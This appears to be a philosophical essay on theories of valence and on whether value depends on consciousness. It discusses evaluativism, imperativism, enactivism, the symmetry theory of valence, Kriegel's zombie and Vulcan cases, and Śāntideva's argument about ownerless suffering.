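The unpleasantness of a burn is different from a prediction error or an urge to pull away. It isn't obvious that unpleasantness is a single thing. In *Valence*, the philosopher Luca Barlassina repeats a joke whose point is that the pleasure of smelling flowers differs from the pleasure of an orgasm.

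Barlassina nevertheless thinks valence may be one kind of thing, for three reasons he takes from earlier work by Carruthers. Very different pleasures activate the same brain network. Paracetamol dulls both physical pain and the pain of rejection. And people can weigh the pleasure of a meal against that of a book, which would be hard if the two pleasures had nothing in common. Carruthers adds that pleasantness and unpleasantness depend on largely separate networks, so they may be two kinds of thing that people can compare.

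One theory is that all pleasant experiences share an intrinsic felt quality, and all unpleasant experiences share another. This fits the ordinary thought that a burn is unpleasant because of how it feels. One objection is that most people can't find a single feeling that all their pleasures share. Ben Bramble, who defends the theory, replies that the feeling may be spread so thinly through an experience that people don't notice it. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to check. The theory also doesn't explain how neurons produce these qualities, or why the unpleasant one would make someone pull their hand away from something hot.

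Carruthers holds that valence is a representation of adaptive value, meaning how much something helps or harms an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. Philosophers call this view evaluativism. The representation needs no concepts. Carruthers thinks a burn can seem very bad, or slightly bad, in a way similar to how someone can see without counting that one tree has more birds than another.

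Imperativists hold that valence is a command. In Manolo Martínez's version, the command concerns the world, so a backache is unpleasant because it contains a command to reduce the damage in the person's back. Barlassina objects that hunger always involves an urge to eat but isn't always unpleasant. He also cites rats with damage to part of the amygdala. Their faces show pleasure at salty tastes, yet they refuse water containing more than 0.2% salt. If their pleasure were a command to get more salt, they would presumably drink it.

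Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward therefore propose that an experience commands something about itself. A pleasant experience has the content "More of me!" and an unpleasant one "Less of me!" A decision-making system receives the command and selects an action to carry it out. When a hot pepper burns someone's mouth, for example, the system selects drinking milk. Barlassina suggests that the damage in the rats cut the link between the command and the action.

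Carruthers has several reasons for preferring his own view to this one.

- Valence carries information about adaptive value, and it guides learning and choice as it does because it carries that information. On the leading theories of representation, this is enough for it to represent value. Even imperativists should therefore accept that it does, and adding a command explains nothing more. Learning, for example, needs only expected value, actual value and the difference between them.

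- Brain areas that store goals or prepare actions lie towards the upper outer surface of the frontal lobes, and commands should appear there. Signals of valence appear mainly elsewhere, in regions such as the ventral striatum, the amygdala, the insula and the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes.

- People stare at gruesome accidents. If the horror of the sight were a command to have less of it, they should look away. If it is a representation of something very bad, it makes sense that it attracts attention.

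The second and third reasons are weaker than the first. Barlassina's commands are instructions *to* a decision-making system, so they could easily originate outside the areas that prepare actions. People may also stare at an accident out of curiosity, despite a command to look away. The first reason is stronger because it explains what valence is for, whereas Barlassina admits he doesn't know why commands like "Less of me!" would have evolved when animals could have managed with urges to act on the world.

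His best reply is that someone with a twisted ankle wants the pain itself to stop, and will take a painkiller that does nothing for the ankle. If the pain's unpleasantness only represented the ankle as being in a bad state, taking the pill would be like disconnecting a smoke alarm during a fire. If the unpleasantness is instead the command "Less of me!", taking the pill makes sense because it reduces the pain.

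Carruthers could extend his account of depression to pain. On that account, a depressed person looks at a blue sky and feels no joy, and the absence of joy then seems bad in its own right. The brain can evaluate its own states as well as the world, so it could also represent a pain as bad because the pain is exhausting and makes it hard to think. But this puts the badness of pain in a second evaluation. It implies that an animal that evaluated only its ankle, and not the pain, would have no reason to mind the pain, which many people will find hard to believe.

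The two theories allow for different mistakes. Saccharin tastes good but provides no energy, so on Carruthers's view the pleasure is an error about the world. On Barlassina's view the pleasure is a command, so it can't be false. They also differ on addictive drugs, because Carruthers holds that the pleasure of taking one misrepresents the drug's adaptive value. He treats a craving without pleasure as an urge that operates without valence. Barlassina can agree about the craving, because he thinks that most motivation has nothing to do with pleasant or unpleasant experience.

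Neither theory explains why a representation or a command should feel like anything. Carruthers thinks valence can be unconscious, and uses this to explain how a pleasant memory interrupts a boring task. So on his view, a representation of badness is not enough to make something hurt. He needs a further account of consciousness, and so does Barlassina if the commands in his theory can occur in a system without experience.

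### Staying alive

Carruthers uses evolution to explain why anything counts as good or bad for an animal, while the enactive approach explains it by what the organism is doing now to stay alive. This approach starts from the work of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela on cells. A cell's chemical reactions produce its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue, with no single part controlling the process. Varela called a 1991 paper on the subject *Organism: A meshwork of selfless selves*.

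Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson argue that such a system engages in sense-making, responding to its surroundings according to what they mean for its survival. Thompson's example in *Mind in Life* (2007) is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar has the same chemistry everywhere, but it is food only for an organism that can live on it.

The swimming needs no overseer either. The bacterium *E. coli* swims roughly straight for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. Its receptors respond to the current concentration of sugar, and slower changes in the receptors preserve a trace of the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so on average it moves towards the sugar.

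Ezequiel Di Paolo (2005) pointed out in *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* that the original theory distinguishes life from death but not better from worse, because a cell either maintains itself or falls apart. He added a requirement called adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and act before it reaches them. Conditions can then be better or worse for it while it is alive.

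The enactive approach thus provides a norm of survival. A thermostat reacts to a cold room, but the cold doesn't threaten the thermostat, so by this standard nothing is at stake for it. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing in air, but it doesn't burn more slowly to conserve wax as the wax runs out. Plants meet the standard, since roots can grow away from salty soil before it kills them. Enactivists can accept this because they think mind and life are continuous. But unless plants have experiences, sense-making can occur without anything feeling good or bad.

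Mistakes are harder for the enactivist to explain. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use. The enactivist can call this an error, because the receptors normally help the bacterium stay alive. But "normally" seems to refer to the history of such bacteria, which brings enactivism closer to Carruthers's view.

A smoker's craving is also a problem, because it works against survival. Di Paolo and others have suggested that habits can maintain themselves, much as cells do. Each cigarette strengthens the habit that leads to the next, so the habit has its own norm, which can conflict with the body's. This describes well how addiction feels. But it also implies that a cigarette is good for the habit, which nobody advising the smoker would count as a reason to smoke.

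The neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Mark Solms both base their accounts of feeling on homeostasis, the process that keeps temperature, blood sugar and other conditions in the body within the limits needed for survival. Damasio thinks feelings are experiences of how this regulation is going, pleasant when it is going well and unpleasant when it isn't. Solms, in *The Hidden Spring* (2021), adds an account of why some regulation becomes conscious. People breathe without noticing it until something goes wrong. In a room full of smoke, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, the need for air becomes overwhelming, and they have to find a way out, which no reflex could do for them. Solms thinks that when an animal has no automatic response to a situation, feelings let it choose between needs and judge how its choices are working out.

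Damasio and Solms both put the roots of feeling in the brainstem, below the cortex. Damasio and his colleagues studied a man who had lost the insula on both sides of his brain to a viral infection and still felt pain and pleasure. Solms also relies on children born with almost no cortex, some of whom laugh and cry at appropriate times. These children can't describe what they feel, so the evidence for their feelings comes from behaviour, as it does with Berridge's rats.

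Homeostatic theories give feelings a function, but feelings are an unreliable guide to the state of the body. Carbon monoxide can kill people without making them feel short of breath, because the urge to breathe depends mostly on carbon dioxide. Pilots who run short of oxygen at high altitude sometimes feel euphoric. It is also unclear why the function requires feelings. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature within limits without them, and a machine with several needs could rank them by urgency. Solms can reply that such a machine would have feelings if its needs were its own and it had to deal with the unexpected. That further claim about consciousness doesn't follow from the usefulness of ranking needs.

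In *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert try to measure what information is worth to a system without referring to feeling. They ask how much less viable the system would become if someone scrambled its information about its surroundings. They count a system as more viable when its entropy is lower, meaning that its possible states are less widely spread. When a living body dies, it drifts from a narrow range of states into a much wider one.

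Suppose a bird has buried food under one of two trees, remembers which, and will starve without it. For simplicity, treat being alive as a single state, with an entropy of 0, and being dead as 1,024 equally likely states, with an entropy of 10 bits. If the bird's memory is intact, it lives, and the entropy is 0. Scrambling removes the correlation between the memory and the food. The bird still remembers a tree, and there is still food under one of them, but the memory is right only half the time. The entropy is then 1 bit for the uncertainty about whether the bird survives, plus half of 10 bits for the chance that it is dead, or 6 bits in total. The value of the information is the difference:

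entropy after scrambling − entropy with the information intact = 6 − 0 = 6 bits

The bird's one bit of information about the food raised its viability by six bits. If the bird also remembers the colour of a leaf by the tree, and scrambling that memory makes no difference to its survival, the memory is information but not what Kolchinsky and Wolpert call semantic information. Information can also have negative value. A moth that steers by a candle and flies into the flame would be more likely to survive if its information about the light were scrambled.

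This is the most exact of the survival accounts, and it doesn't depend on a centre. But the result depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Scrambling a thermostat's information about the temperature does the thermostat no harm. If the system is the whole house, the same scrambling might freeze the pipes and wreck the house, so the information has value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest looking for the boundaries that give a system the most semantic information. Even then, the measure shows only what helps a system persist. It would give a high score to information that kept someone alive through years of agony, without taking the agony into account.

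### Valence as symmetry

A much bolder proposal is that valence is identical with a mathematical property of experience. In *Principia Qualia*, Johnson (2017) assumes that every conscious experience has a mathematical object that exactly matches its structure, and that this object has features, such as a shape, that can be studied mathematically. Johnson also assumes that some experiences really do feel better than others, by amounts that could in principle be measured. The proposal is that the pleasantness of an experience corresponds to the symmetry of its mathematical object, which is the extent to which the object stays the same under changes such as rotation or reflection.

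Johnson doesn't derive this from the assumptions. He argues that valence seems to be a simple property of a whole experience, so one should look for a simple property of the whole object. He then cites hints that this property involves regularity or harmony. Babies of two to four months seem to prefer harmonious sounds to dissonant ones, and hearing two favourite songs at once is worse than hearing either alone. But these observations fit equally well with the idea that harmony causes pleasure, as sugar does, rather than being what pleasure is.

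The book inspired the founding of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI) two years later, according to QRI's *PrincipiaQualia*. QRI's later *Symmetry Theory of Valence* presents the idea as a law of nature that holds for every conscious system, but it is still a hypothesis. Johnson wrote that the ideal test would compare the symmetry of many people's experiences with their reports of how pleasant those experiences were, and that neither the theory nor the data for this existed.

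He suggested indirect tests in the meantime. One is to see whether pleasant brain states are easier to compress, as a computer file is when it contains repeated patterns. Another is to stimulate the thalamus with weak magnetic pulses at harmonious frequencies, such as 1, 2, 4 and 6 hertz, and then at frequencies slightly out of tune, such as 1.01, 2.01, 3.98 and 6.02. The harmonious frequencies should feel much better. These tests assume that symmetry in the brain goes with symmetry in the mathematical object, so a failed test might only show that this assumption was wrong.

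*A review of principia qualia* mainly disputes that assumption. It objects that Johnson skips the many levels between physics and experience, and that using physical symmetry as a proxy would imply that a uniform rock is happy. Strictly, the hypothesis is about the symmetry of an experience, so a rock without experience has no valence. But applying the theory then requires first working out which physical systems have experiences and which object corresponds to each experience. Johnson replied that symmetry often appears at several scales at once, so it may help link physics to experience.

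The review also objects that many good experiences are interesting, and that interest has more to do with complexity than with symmetry. Johnson noted that maximising symmetry would sharply reduce the quantity that integrated information theory identifies with consciousness. If both theories were true, a perfectly blissful experience might therefore be barely conscious.

Choosing the mathematical object is also a problem. A circle has endless symmetries when described as a shape but hardly any when described as a long list of coordinates. QRI accepts that the theory would be ill-defined if the choice were arbitrary. It suggests choosing the object that requires the least transformation of the physical description, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that the object's symmetry is what makes a burn hurt.

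If the hypothesis were true, it would explain more than any other account here, because it would tell us what unpleasantness is in any conscious system. It would be consistent with addiction, since a craving can drive behaviour whatever the symmetry of the experience. Valence also wouldn't need its own place in the brain, because symmetry is a property of the whole object. But that object must have definite boundaries, and QRI lists finding them among the problems that have to be solved first. If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right that there is often no fact about exactly when an experience begins, there may be no single object whose symmetry anyone could measure.

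## Ways of grounding value in experience

A complete account of how the cook's brain makes a burn unpleasant would not explain why an unpleasant burn is bad. The simplest answer is that it is bad because of how it feels. Philosophers who favour this answer disagree about whether all experience has value or only pleasant and unpleasant experience, and about whether anything besides experience has value.

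### Two theses

Kammerer separates a modest thesis, Phenomenal Value, from a more ambitious one. Phenomenal Value is the thesis that some standard phenomenal properties ground intrinsic value, or would if anything had them. A phenomenal property is a way that a mental state feels, such as the hurting of a burn. A property is standard if people who believe in phenomenal experience think it is common, so nobody can defend the thesis by inventing an exotic feeling. The thesis requires only one such property, so if hurting makes a situation bad, Phenomenal Value is true even if no other feeling matters.

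The ambitious thesis, Exclusive Phenomenal Value, adds that no other property that anything actually has grounds intrinsic value. Roughly, nothing has value without consciousness. Kammerer means full grounding, in which value holds entirely in virtue of one thing, so other things can still be part of a ground. Someone who accepts the thesis can think that a real friendship is better than an illusion that feels the same, provided they also think that a friendship in which nobody felt anything would be worthless.

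Neither thesis refers to a centre of experience. If a burn is bad because it hurts, it is presumably bad whether the hurting happens in one part of the brain or in many.

Kammerer argues for the modest thesis with a case he calls Pure Suffering, in which Piotr goes through an hour of pain every night. Trauma, bad memories and attempts to escape can help make an ordinary pain bad, but Piotr has none of these. If his hour of pain is still terrible, they can't be the reason.

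Kammerer admits that Pure Suffering doesn't rule out every rival to the view that the feeling makes the hour bad. During the hour, Piotr presumably judges that his state is awful and desperately wants it to stop. Someone who thinks frustrated desires make a life go badly can say the desire makes the hour bad. Kammerer later imagines a Piotr who has the desire and the judgement without the feeling, but he doesn't expect everyone to react to that case the same way. So Pure Suffering establishes that the badness lies within the hour, but the feeling is only the most obvious candidate for its source.

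Phenomenal Value would also explain some common practices. Surgeons use drugs to prevent conscious pain, and hardly anyone worries whether some unconscious counterpart of pain continues in the patient's brain. People care about dogs and cows for their own sake but not about bacteria, and they argue about lobsters because they aren't sure that lobsters feel anything. This support is fairly weak, because conscious pain also has more effects than unconscious pain, and people might care about those effects.

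The exclusive thesis is less well supported. Its best support is the intuition that a physical copy of our world without experience would be worthless, but Kammerer doesn't clearly share that intuition. Such a world would still contain complex systems, natural beauty, and creatures with purely functional beliefs and desires.

### The zombie's life

Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, starts from an intuition about the life of a zombie, an imagined being that is physically and functionally like a person but has no phenomenal experience. He imagines a zombie version of himself that goes to the office, prepares classes and submits papers to journals. Its life might be useful to students and inspiring to relatives, but Kriegel thinks nothing in it could be good or bad *for the zombie*.

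He wrote the chapter for *The Importance of Being Conscious* (Oxford University Press, 2026), a collection edited by Geoffrey Lee and Adam Pautz. An advance listing gave a release date of 3 December 2026, so the book may not be out yet.

To bring out the intuition, Kriegel supposes that God tells someone they will irreversibly become a zombie in 24 hours. The good news is that the zombie will live for 900 years, put together a magnificent art collection and write a book that transforms philosophy. Kriegel expects a person thinking only of their own welfare to feel cheated. The devil then threatens to destroy the zombie after a week or two and replace it with an exact replica unless the person does him a favour. Kriegel thinks the favour isn't worth the trouble, because it makes no difference to the person whether the zombie is replaced.

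Charles Siewert had earlier asked people to choose between their expected life and one with all the same benefits except consciousness. Shepherd, in *Consciousness and Moral Status* (2018), thinks most people would choose to stay conscious, but points out that we can't tell from this choice what they value about it. Neil Levy finds it very hard to judge how much a zombie, a person without consciousness, has lost, because it still responds to colours and music and has states that work just as pleasure and pain do.

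Flowers also pose a problem for Kriegel, because they seem to do better with sun and water even though they feel nothing. He replies that a flower fares well only in the sense in which a rusting corkscrew fares badly. This reply overlooks the difference that matters to enactivists. Wilting ends a process that the flower itself keeps going, while rust is bad only for people who want to open wine. But Kriegel can accept this difference and still say that people want more from their lives than to stay alive.

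The zombie-life intuition is about what is good *for* someone, so it doesn't establish Exclusive Phenomenal Value. A zombie's plays might be good simpliciter even if writing them didn't benefit the zombie.

### Only pleasure and pain

Kriegel considers five explanations of the intuition. The first is a broad hedonism about welfare, which counts every experience with valence, including hope, awe and nostalgia. A zombie has no experiences, so on this view its life can't be good or bad for it.

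Kriegel thinks hedonism misjudges some lives. He compares Shakespeare, who writes one brilliant play after another, with Sisyphus, who in Greek myth has to push a rock up a hill forever. If the two feel exactly the same joy and fulfilment, a hedonist has to say that their lives are equally good for them. If Sisyphus then gets one extra second of tasting a wonderful strawberry, a hedonist has to say that his life is better. Kriegel would still choose Shakespeare's. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a simulated life, prompts a similar intuition. A hedonist can reply that Shakespeare's life attracts us because of what it gave to everyone else, which is hard to ignore when we compare the two lives.

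In another of Kriegel's cases, which doesn't depend on achievement, God foresees that the rest of a person's life will contain slightly more unpleasantness than pleasure, though no torture and a fair amount of joy, and offers to turn the person into a zombie instead. If the pleasures come to 48 units and the displeasures to 50, the total is −2, and a hedonist should accept the offer. Kriegel would decline. In an earlier survey, *The Value of Consciousness*, he made the coming life considerably more painful than pleasant and still thought most people would choose it. He concludes that being conscious is worth something apart from how pleasant it is, as Thomas Nagel had argued.

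I put less weight on this case than Kriegel does. He says that becoming a zombie seems to him tantamount to death, and people would fear death whether or not bare consciousness had any value. Their refusal to become zombies may show how they feel about dying, and little about what a mildly unpleasant life is worth.

### Vulcans

The philosopher David Chalmers calls conscious beings without valence "Vulcans". A Vulcan could smell fresh coffee, remember seeing a panda at the zoo and suddenly realise how to solve a problem, but none of this would feel good or bad.

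Chalmers considers a well-known case in which pushing a man off a bridge into a trolley's path is the only way to stop it from running over five people. Most people are reluctant to push him. Chalmers thinks they would lose most of that reluctance if they learned that the man was a zombie, but keep much of it if he was a Vulcan. Kriegel applies this to one's own future by imagining someone who expects to become a zombie and then learns that they will become a Vulcan instead. They would probably be very relieved, since they will at least still be there, but a hedonist has to say that they have gained nothing.

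Kriegel's second explanation can account for the relief. It keeps the claim that only experiences make a life better or worse, but allows experiences without valence to count. Richard Kraut thinks any experience that comes from realising our natural potential makes life better. Willem van der Deijl thinks novelty and self-understanding do, beyond any enjoyment of them. On this explanation, zombies still have no welfare, Vulcans can have good lives, and ordinary experiences can outweigh a small surplus of unpleasantness.

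An immortal Vulcan raises a problem. Suppose a year as a Vulcan is worth 1 and a year of bliss is worth 1,000. Then 900 years of bliss are worth 900,000, and an immortal Vulcan passes that total after 900,000 years. Giving each Vulcan year a lower positive value only delays this. Kriegel would choose the bliss without hesitation. Kraut or van der Deijl could say that each further year adds less, so the total never passes some limit. The obvious reason for this is that endless life gets boring, but Vulcans can't be bored, because boredom is unpleasant.

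This objection is about how value is added up, not about Vulcans. A hedonist who adds it up in the same way has to say that an endless life with one faint pleasure a year is eventually better than 900 years of bliss, so both sides need a better method.

Kriegel's other objection concerns two Vulcan physicists, Einstein and Tweinstein, who live in different universes. They have identical experiences and arrive at the same theory on the same evidence, but the theory is true only in Einstein's universe. Kriegel thinks Einstein has the better life, and anyone who judges a life only by its experiences must disagree.

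### Which experiences carry value

Vulcans seem to show that consciousness as such has value. In *The Value of Cognitive Experience*, Lennon tests this by imagining subjects who have almost nothing else. Sensory Coma Sam can't think, want anything or feel pleasure or pain, and experiences only random coloured items passing through the visual field. Cognitive Coma Kim is the same but experiences only random numerals. If every experience is good for the one who has it, both lives are at least slightly good. Lennon thinks neither life is, because nothing matters to Sam or Kim. They lack conscious valenced attitudes, such as wanting, liking or being displeased by something.

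A defender of consciousness as such could say that Sam's experience has too little value for anyone to notice, since intuition probably can't tell a very small value from none. Even so, the cases of Sam and Kim cast doubt on what the Vulcan case shows. Vulcans seem to be interested in things, and Kriegel allows that they might care about their own lives, because caring need not itself feel good or bad. But if a Vulcan cares about something, her life may be worth living because things matter to her rather than because she is conscious. If she cares about nothing, she is more like a very clever Kim, and becoming her is much less of a relief. Kriegel concedes that he may not be imagining a life without valence vividly enough.

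Lennon still thinks conscious thought matters a great deal. Suppose someone at a dinner party suddenly loses all experience of thinking and understanding, but keeps every sensory experience. Their welfare drops, though not to zero, since they can still enjoy the wine. On Lennon's account, thought matters because it gives people more things to enjoy or want, not because it is good in itself. Without it, the guest can like the taste of the wine but can't be pleased that the bottle was a thank-you present. Friendship, jokes and intellectual achievements also stop contributing to the guest's welfare, because nobody can consciously care about them without being able to think about them.

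The same ability gives people more to suffer from. Some patients with chronic pain who had a prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that damages the front of the brain, said afterwards that the pain was still there but no longer bothered them. Lennon infers that worrying had made their lives worse, so not every conscious thought is good for the thinker. This is weaker evidence than the examples of Sam and Kim, because the patients may have suffered from the emotion in their worry rather than the thought. Lennon replies that emotion and thought aren't fully separable.

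Shepherd has a stricter test for value within an experience. The experience must include an evaluation that essentially involves affect, meaning emotion, pleasure or pain. He compares Koharu, an expert wine taster who has become depressed, with Saanvi, who knows little about art. Koharu can still tell that a wine is excellent, but tasting it gives her no joy. Saanvi wanders into a room of Rothko paintings and finds herself weeping. Koharu's evaluation is more accurate, but Shepherd thinks that only Saanvi's experience is valuable.

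Kriegel's survey raises yearning as a difficulty for this view. To yearn for something is to evaluate it positively, but yearning feels bad, and a life full of it seems worse for that reason. So the feeling seems to determine whether the experience is good or bad, and the evaluation seems to add nothing. Shepherd has some room to respond, because he claims only that such experiences have some value or disvalue, and he thinks mixed states like nostalgia can be good partly because of how their painful side combines with the rest.

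Andrew Lee holds that only pleasant and painful experience has intrinsic value, so consciousness as such is neutral. Kriegel offers an analogy in which fish and birds are the only valuable animals. Some animals would then be valuable, but not because they were animals. Lee's view is compatible with Phenomenal Value, which requires only that one kind of feeling matter.

Vulcans could also matter without having any welfare. In *Consciousness Is Sublime*, Niikawa (2025) argues that consciousness has aesthetic value, much as a mountain range does, and that even beings without valence therefore deserve moral consideration. The argument rests on the awe Niikawa feels when reflecting on how mysterious and complex consciousness is. If the argument works, it gives us a reason not to push the Vulcan off the bridge, but it doesn't explain why someone would be relieved, for their own sake, to become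 a Vulcan.

### Where the extra value comes from

Kriegel's third explanation uses Moore's idea of an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Moore's main example was the appreciation of a beautiful object, which he thought was worth far more than the object and the feeling taken separately. On this explanation, a life is good because of its experiences and because of organic unities that include an experience, and a zombie has neither. Shakespeare has a better life than Sisyphus because he enjoys doing something worthwhile.

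The view also gives a sensible answer to a question from Brad Hooker about two people who have enjoyed the same worthwhile things to the same extent, except that one had a nicer dream. The dreamer's life seems very slightly better, and the view implies that it is, because pleasant experiences also count on their own.

Kriegel shows what is odd about organic unities with some arithmetic. Say that Shakespeare's enjoyment, taken alone, adds 10 units to his welfare. His play *Troilus and Cressida*, taken alone, adds 0. But his enjoyment of writing that play adds 18. A salesman gets just as much enjoyment from composing spam about refinancing, and this adds only 10. So Shakespeare has 8 units that the sum of the parts can't account for:

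18 − (10 + 0) = 8

If Shakespeare's enjoyment of writing a play is worth 10 to him, the play 0, and the two together 18, the extra 8 units can't come from the enjoyment, because a salesman gets the same enjoyment from writing spam emails. They can't come from the relation between the enjoyment and its object either, because the salesman enjoys writing his emails in the same way. If that relation were worth 8, the salesman would have 18 too, and the whole would equal the sum of its parts (10 + 0 + 8), so it wouldn't be an organic unity. The only remaining difference is between the play and the spam. But the play on its own must be worth 0 to Shakespeare, since otherwise a zombie would have a better life for having written it, and the parts of an organic unity keep the values they had outside it. The extra 8 units therefore exist because of the play, even though the play is still worth nothing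 to him.

Someone might answer that harmless things often combine into something harmful. Carbon monoxide is harmful, for example, although carbon and oxygen generally aren't. Kriegel replies that the particular atoms in a harmful molecule do some of the harm.

I think a better answer is that Kriegel's description of the relation leaves out that Shakespeare, unlike the salesman, enjoys something excellent. *Enjoying something excellent* could be worth 8 units to a person even if excellence alone is worth nothing to them, since a play can be excellent without being good for anybody. This answer gives up organic unities, because the value of the whole now equals the sum of the values of its parts. It also doesn't explain why enjoying excellent things should be especially good for people, but that is a more ordinary question.

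Kriegel's fourth explanation counts the values differently. Thomas Hurka had distinguished wholes whose parts keep their values from wholes whose parts change value when they come together. In the second kind, the play's value rises from 0 to 8 when Shakespeare enjoys it, so adding the values of the parts gives the right total.

| | Enjoyment | Thing enjoyed | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play, third explanation | 10 | 0 | 18 |
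| Play, fourth explanation | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Spam, either explanation | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Christine Korsgaard's example of a painting supports this way of counting. The painting has no value if it is locked in a closet forever, but when people can look at it, it is good for its own sake and not merely as a way to produce pleasant experiences. Similarly, parents who take comfort in their children's love are better off if the children really love them, but love that never affected the parents' experience would not benefit them.

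The puzzle is why the play changes in value and the spam doesn't. Enjoyment can't be enough to give something value, or the spam would get 8 units as well. Kriegel says that experience "unlocks" a potential value that some things already have. Gwen Bradford objects that those things must then be special before anyone experiences them. If so, it is hard to see why a zombie's life full of them is no better for the zombie than a life without them.

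The enactivists' example of sugar, which is food only for some organisms, suggests the reply that a real difference between two things can matter to some beings and not to others. But while biochemists can explain how sugar nourishes a cell, nobody has a comparable explanation of how enjoyment unlocks the value of a play. Kriegel accepts that one is still needed, but prefers the fourth explanation to the rest.

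### Zero value and no value

Kriegel thinks a life with a value of zero differs from a life with no value at all, just as an empty bank account differs from having no account. He imagines a "mombie", a person with a full and stormy inner life whose good and bad experiences exactly cancel out. The mombie's life has a value of zero, whereas the zombie's life has no value for the zombie.

The explanations so far seem to miss this difference. They add up what is good or bad in each life, and the total is 0 for both the mombie, whose goods and bads cancel out, and the zombie, who has none.

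The earlier argument seemed to commit hedonists to preferring a zombie's life to one worth −2, because 0 is more than −2. They can avoid that conclusion if the zombie's life has no value at all, rather than a value of 0. But by the same reasoning they couldn't say that someone in unbearable agony would be better off permanently unconscious, and most of them would want to say that.

Kriegel's fifth explanation fits the difference best. It is that only conscious beings have welfare, whatever welfare consists of. On this view a zombie, like a stone, is the wrong kind of thing to have a good or bad life. This explanation is also the most modest of the five, because it involves no claim about what makes a life good.

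The weakness of the claim that only conscious beings have welfare is that it needs a reason. We normally decide who can have welfare by first deciding what welfare is. If it consists of pleasure and pain, anything that can feel them can have welfare, but if it consists of getting what one wants, anything with wants can have it, perhaps including zombies. So the claim seems to follow from one of the other four explanations, if it follows at all. Kriegel points out that this helps the other four, because each can now explain the missing value in two steps. A zombie can't have the things that make a life good or bad, so it isn't a subject of welfare, and therefore its life has no level of welfare.

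### Good lives without experience

One can also reject the intuition. Shelly Kagan asks readers to imagine robots on a distant planet that behave much as people do but have no experiences. A scientist from Earth captures a small one and is about to cut it open when its mother rushes up and begs for its life. Kagan asks whether it would be wrong to go ahead.

Kriegel thinks it obviously wouldn't be, because the scientist would only be rearranging metal plates. That is a poor argument, since surgery and murder can both be described as only rearranging cells. His better argument is that Kagan describes the mother as "desperately" pleading and as angry, and readers have only ever met that behaviour in beings with feelings, so they may be responding to the feelings they expect and not to the robot in the story. Kagan could reply that zombies raise the same problem, because readers who are told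 that a zombie feels nothing may picture something much more like a machine than a person, and then find it easy to dismiss.

Kriegel also considers an offer to become a rich and handsome zombie. Roger Crisp suggested to him that wealth and good looks are simply dull prizes, and that becoming a zombie who wrote plays that made Shakespeare's look superficial might be more tempting. Kriegel agrees that this is more tempting, but only as a sacrifice, because it would be good for the world but the person who gave up consciousness would get nothing.

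Bradford's own choice is harder to dismiss. If the alternative were death, she would much rather become a zombie that finished her projects. Kriegel thinks she should be just as happy for a colleague, an unrelated zombie or God to finish them, which would mean that she values the finished work. But many people want to finish their work *themselves*, and someone who thinks that achievement is good for the achiever will say that Bradford misses out on this good if a substitute finishes her projects. Her preference also seems to depend on whether the zombie would still be Bradford.

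Bradford is one of the few philosophers who deny that welfare requires consciousness, but Niikawa notes that even they accept that conscious experiences contribute the most to it. Bradford objects to a combination of views that most welfare theorists hold. They believe that some things besides experience are good for people, usually because of cases like the experience machine, but that only conscious beings can have welfare. If an achievement can benefit someone in a way that goes beyond how it feels, these theorists need to explain why it can't benefit a being that feels nothing.

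Kriegel admits that his intuition can't refute someone who reasons in the opposite direction. A philosopher who is sure that achievement and knowledge are good for whoever has them, whether or not they are felt, can conclude that zombies have better and worse lives and that the intuition is wrong. Kriegel's case against this rests on finding it "strictly unfathomable" that he should want to become a rich and handsome zombie. Someone who doesn't share that reaction has little reason to accept any of his five explanations.

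## Whether an experience can be good or bad without an owner

If the pain of a burn has no owner, it seems to be bad for nobody, and then perhaps it is not bad. The Indian Buddhist Śāntideva also starts from the lack of an owner in a Sanskrit poem, but he concludes that everybody's pain matters equally. He probably lived between the late seventh and the mid-eighth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

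### Śāntideva's argument

The poem, the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, is a guide to becoming a bodhisattva, someone who seeks enlightenment in order to free all beings from suffering. In verses 101 to 103 of the eighth chapter, Śāntideva compares a person with an army. An army is nothing over and above its soldiers, and he thinks a person is likewise nothing over and above a series of physical and mental events. With the unstated steps filled in, his argument is this:

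1. A person is only a series or collection of events, and series and collections are not real things in their own right.
2. So nobody really exists to own any suffering.
3. So no suffering is really more mine than yours.
4. Everyone agrees that we should prevent suffering.
5. What makes suffering bad is what it is like, whoever has it and even if nobody does.
6. So if we should prevent any suffering, we should prevent all of it, and nobody has a reason to put their own first.

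The hidden premise is number 5. Śāntideva comes close to stating it in verse 102, which a translation on the Tsadra Foundation's website renders as "Since pain is pain, it is to be dispelled." But the agreement in premise 4 does not support it. In a version of the argument quoted in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* (Harris 2011), Mark Siderits, a philosopher who defends the argument, acknowledges that people typically agree only about their own pain. An egoist, for example, wants his burns to stop because they are his.

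Śāntideva may not have written the verses on ownerless suffering. Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) report that the verses appear to be later additions to the poem. Harris suggests that they may be meditation exercises rather than an argument. Philosophers have nevertheless treated them as an argument, and it is worth testing.

### A pain that nobody has

Paul Williams, a scholar of Buddhism, objects that a pain without a subject makes no sense, because being in pain is a state that someone is in or a change that someone undergoes. Similarly, a limp is a way of walking, so there cannot be a limp without someone who walks.

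In *The Reality of Altruism*, Siderits (2000) replies by distinguishing two levels of truth, as Buddhist philosophers commonly do. It is conventionally true that persons exist, because it is useful to talk about them. It is not ultimately true, because a complete list of what exists would include the events in a person's life but not the person. At the conventional level every pain belongs to somebody, so Śāntideva doesn't have to believe in pains with nobody to feel them. Siderits admits, though, that at the ultimate level there are pains and no one who has them.

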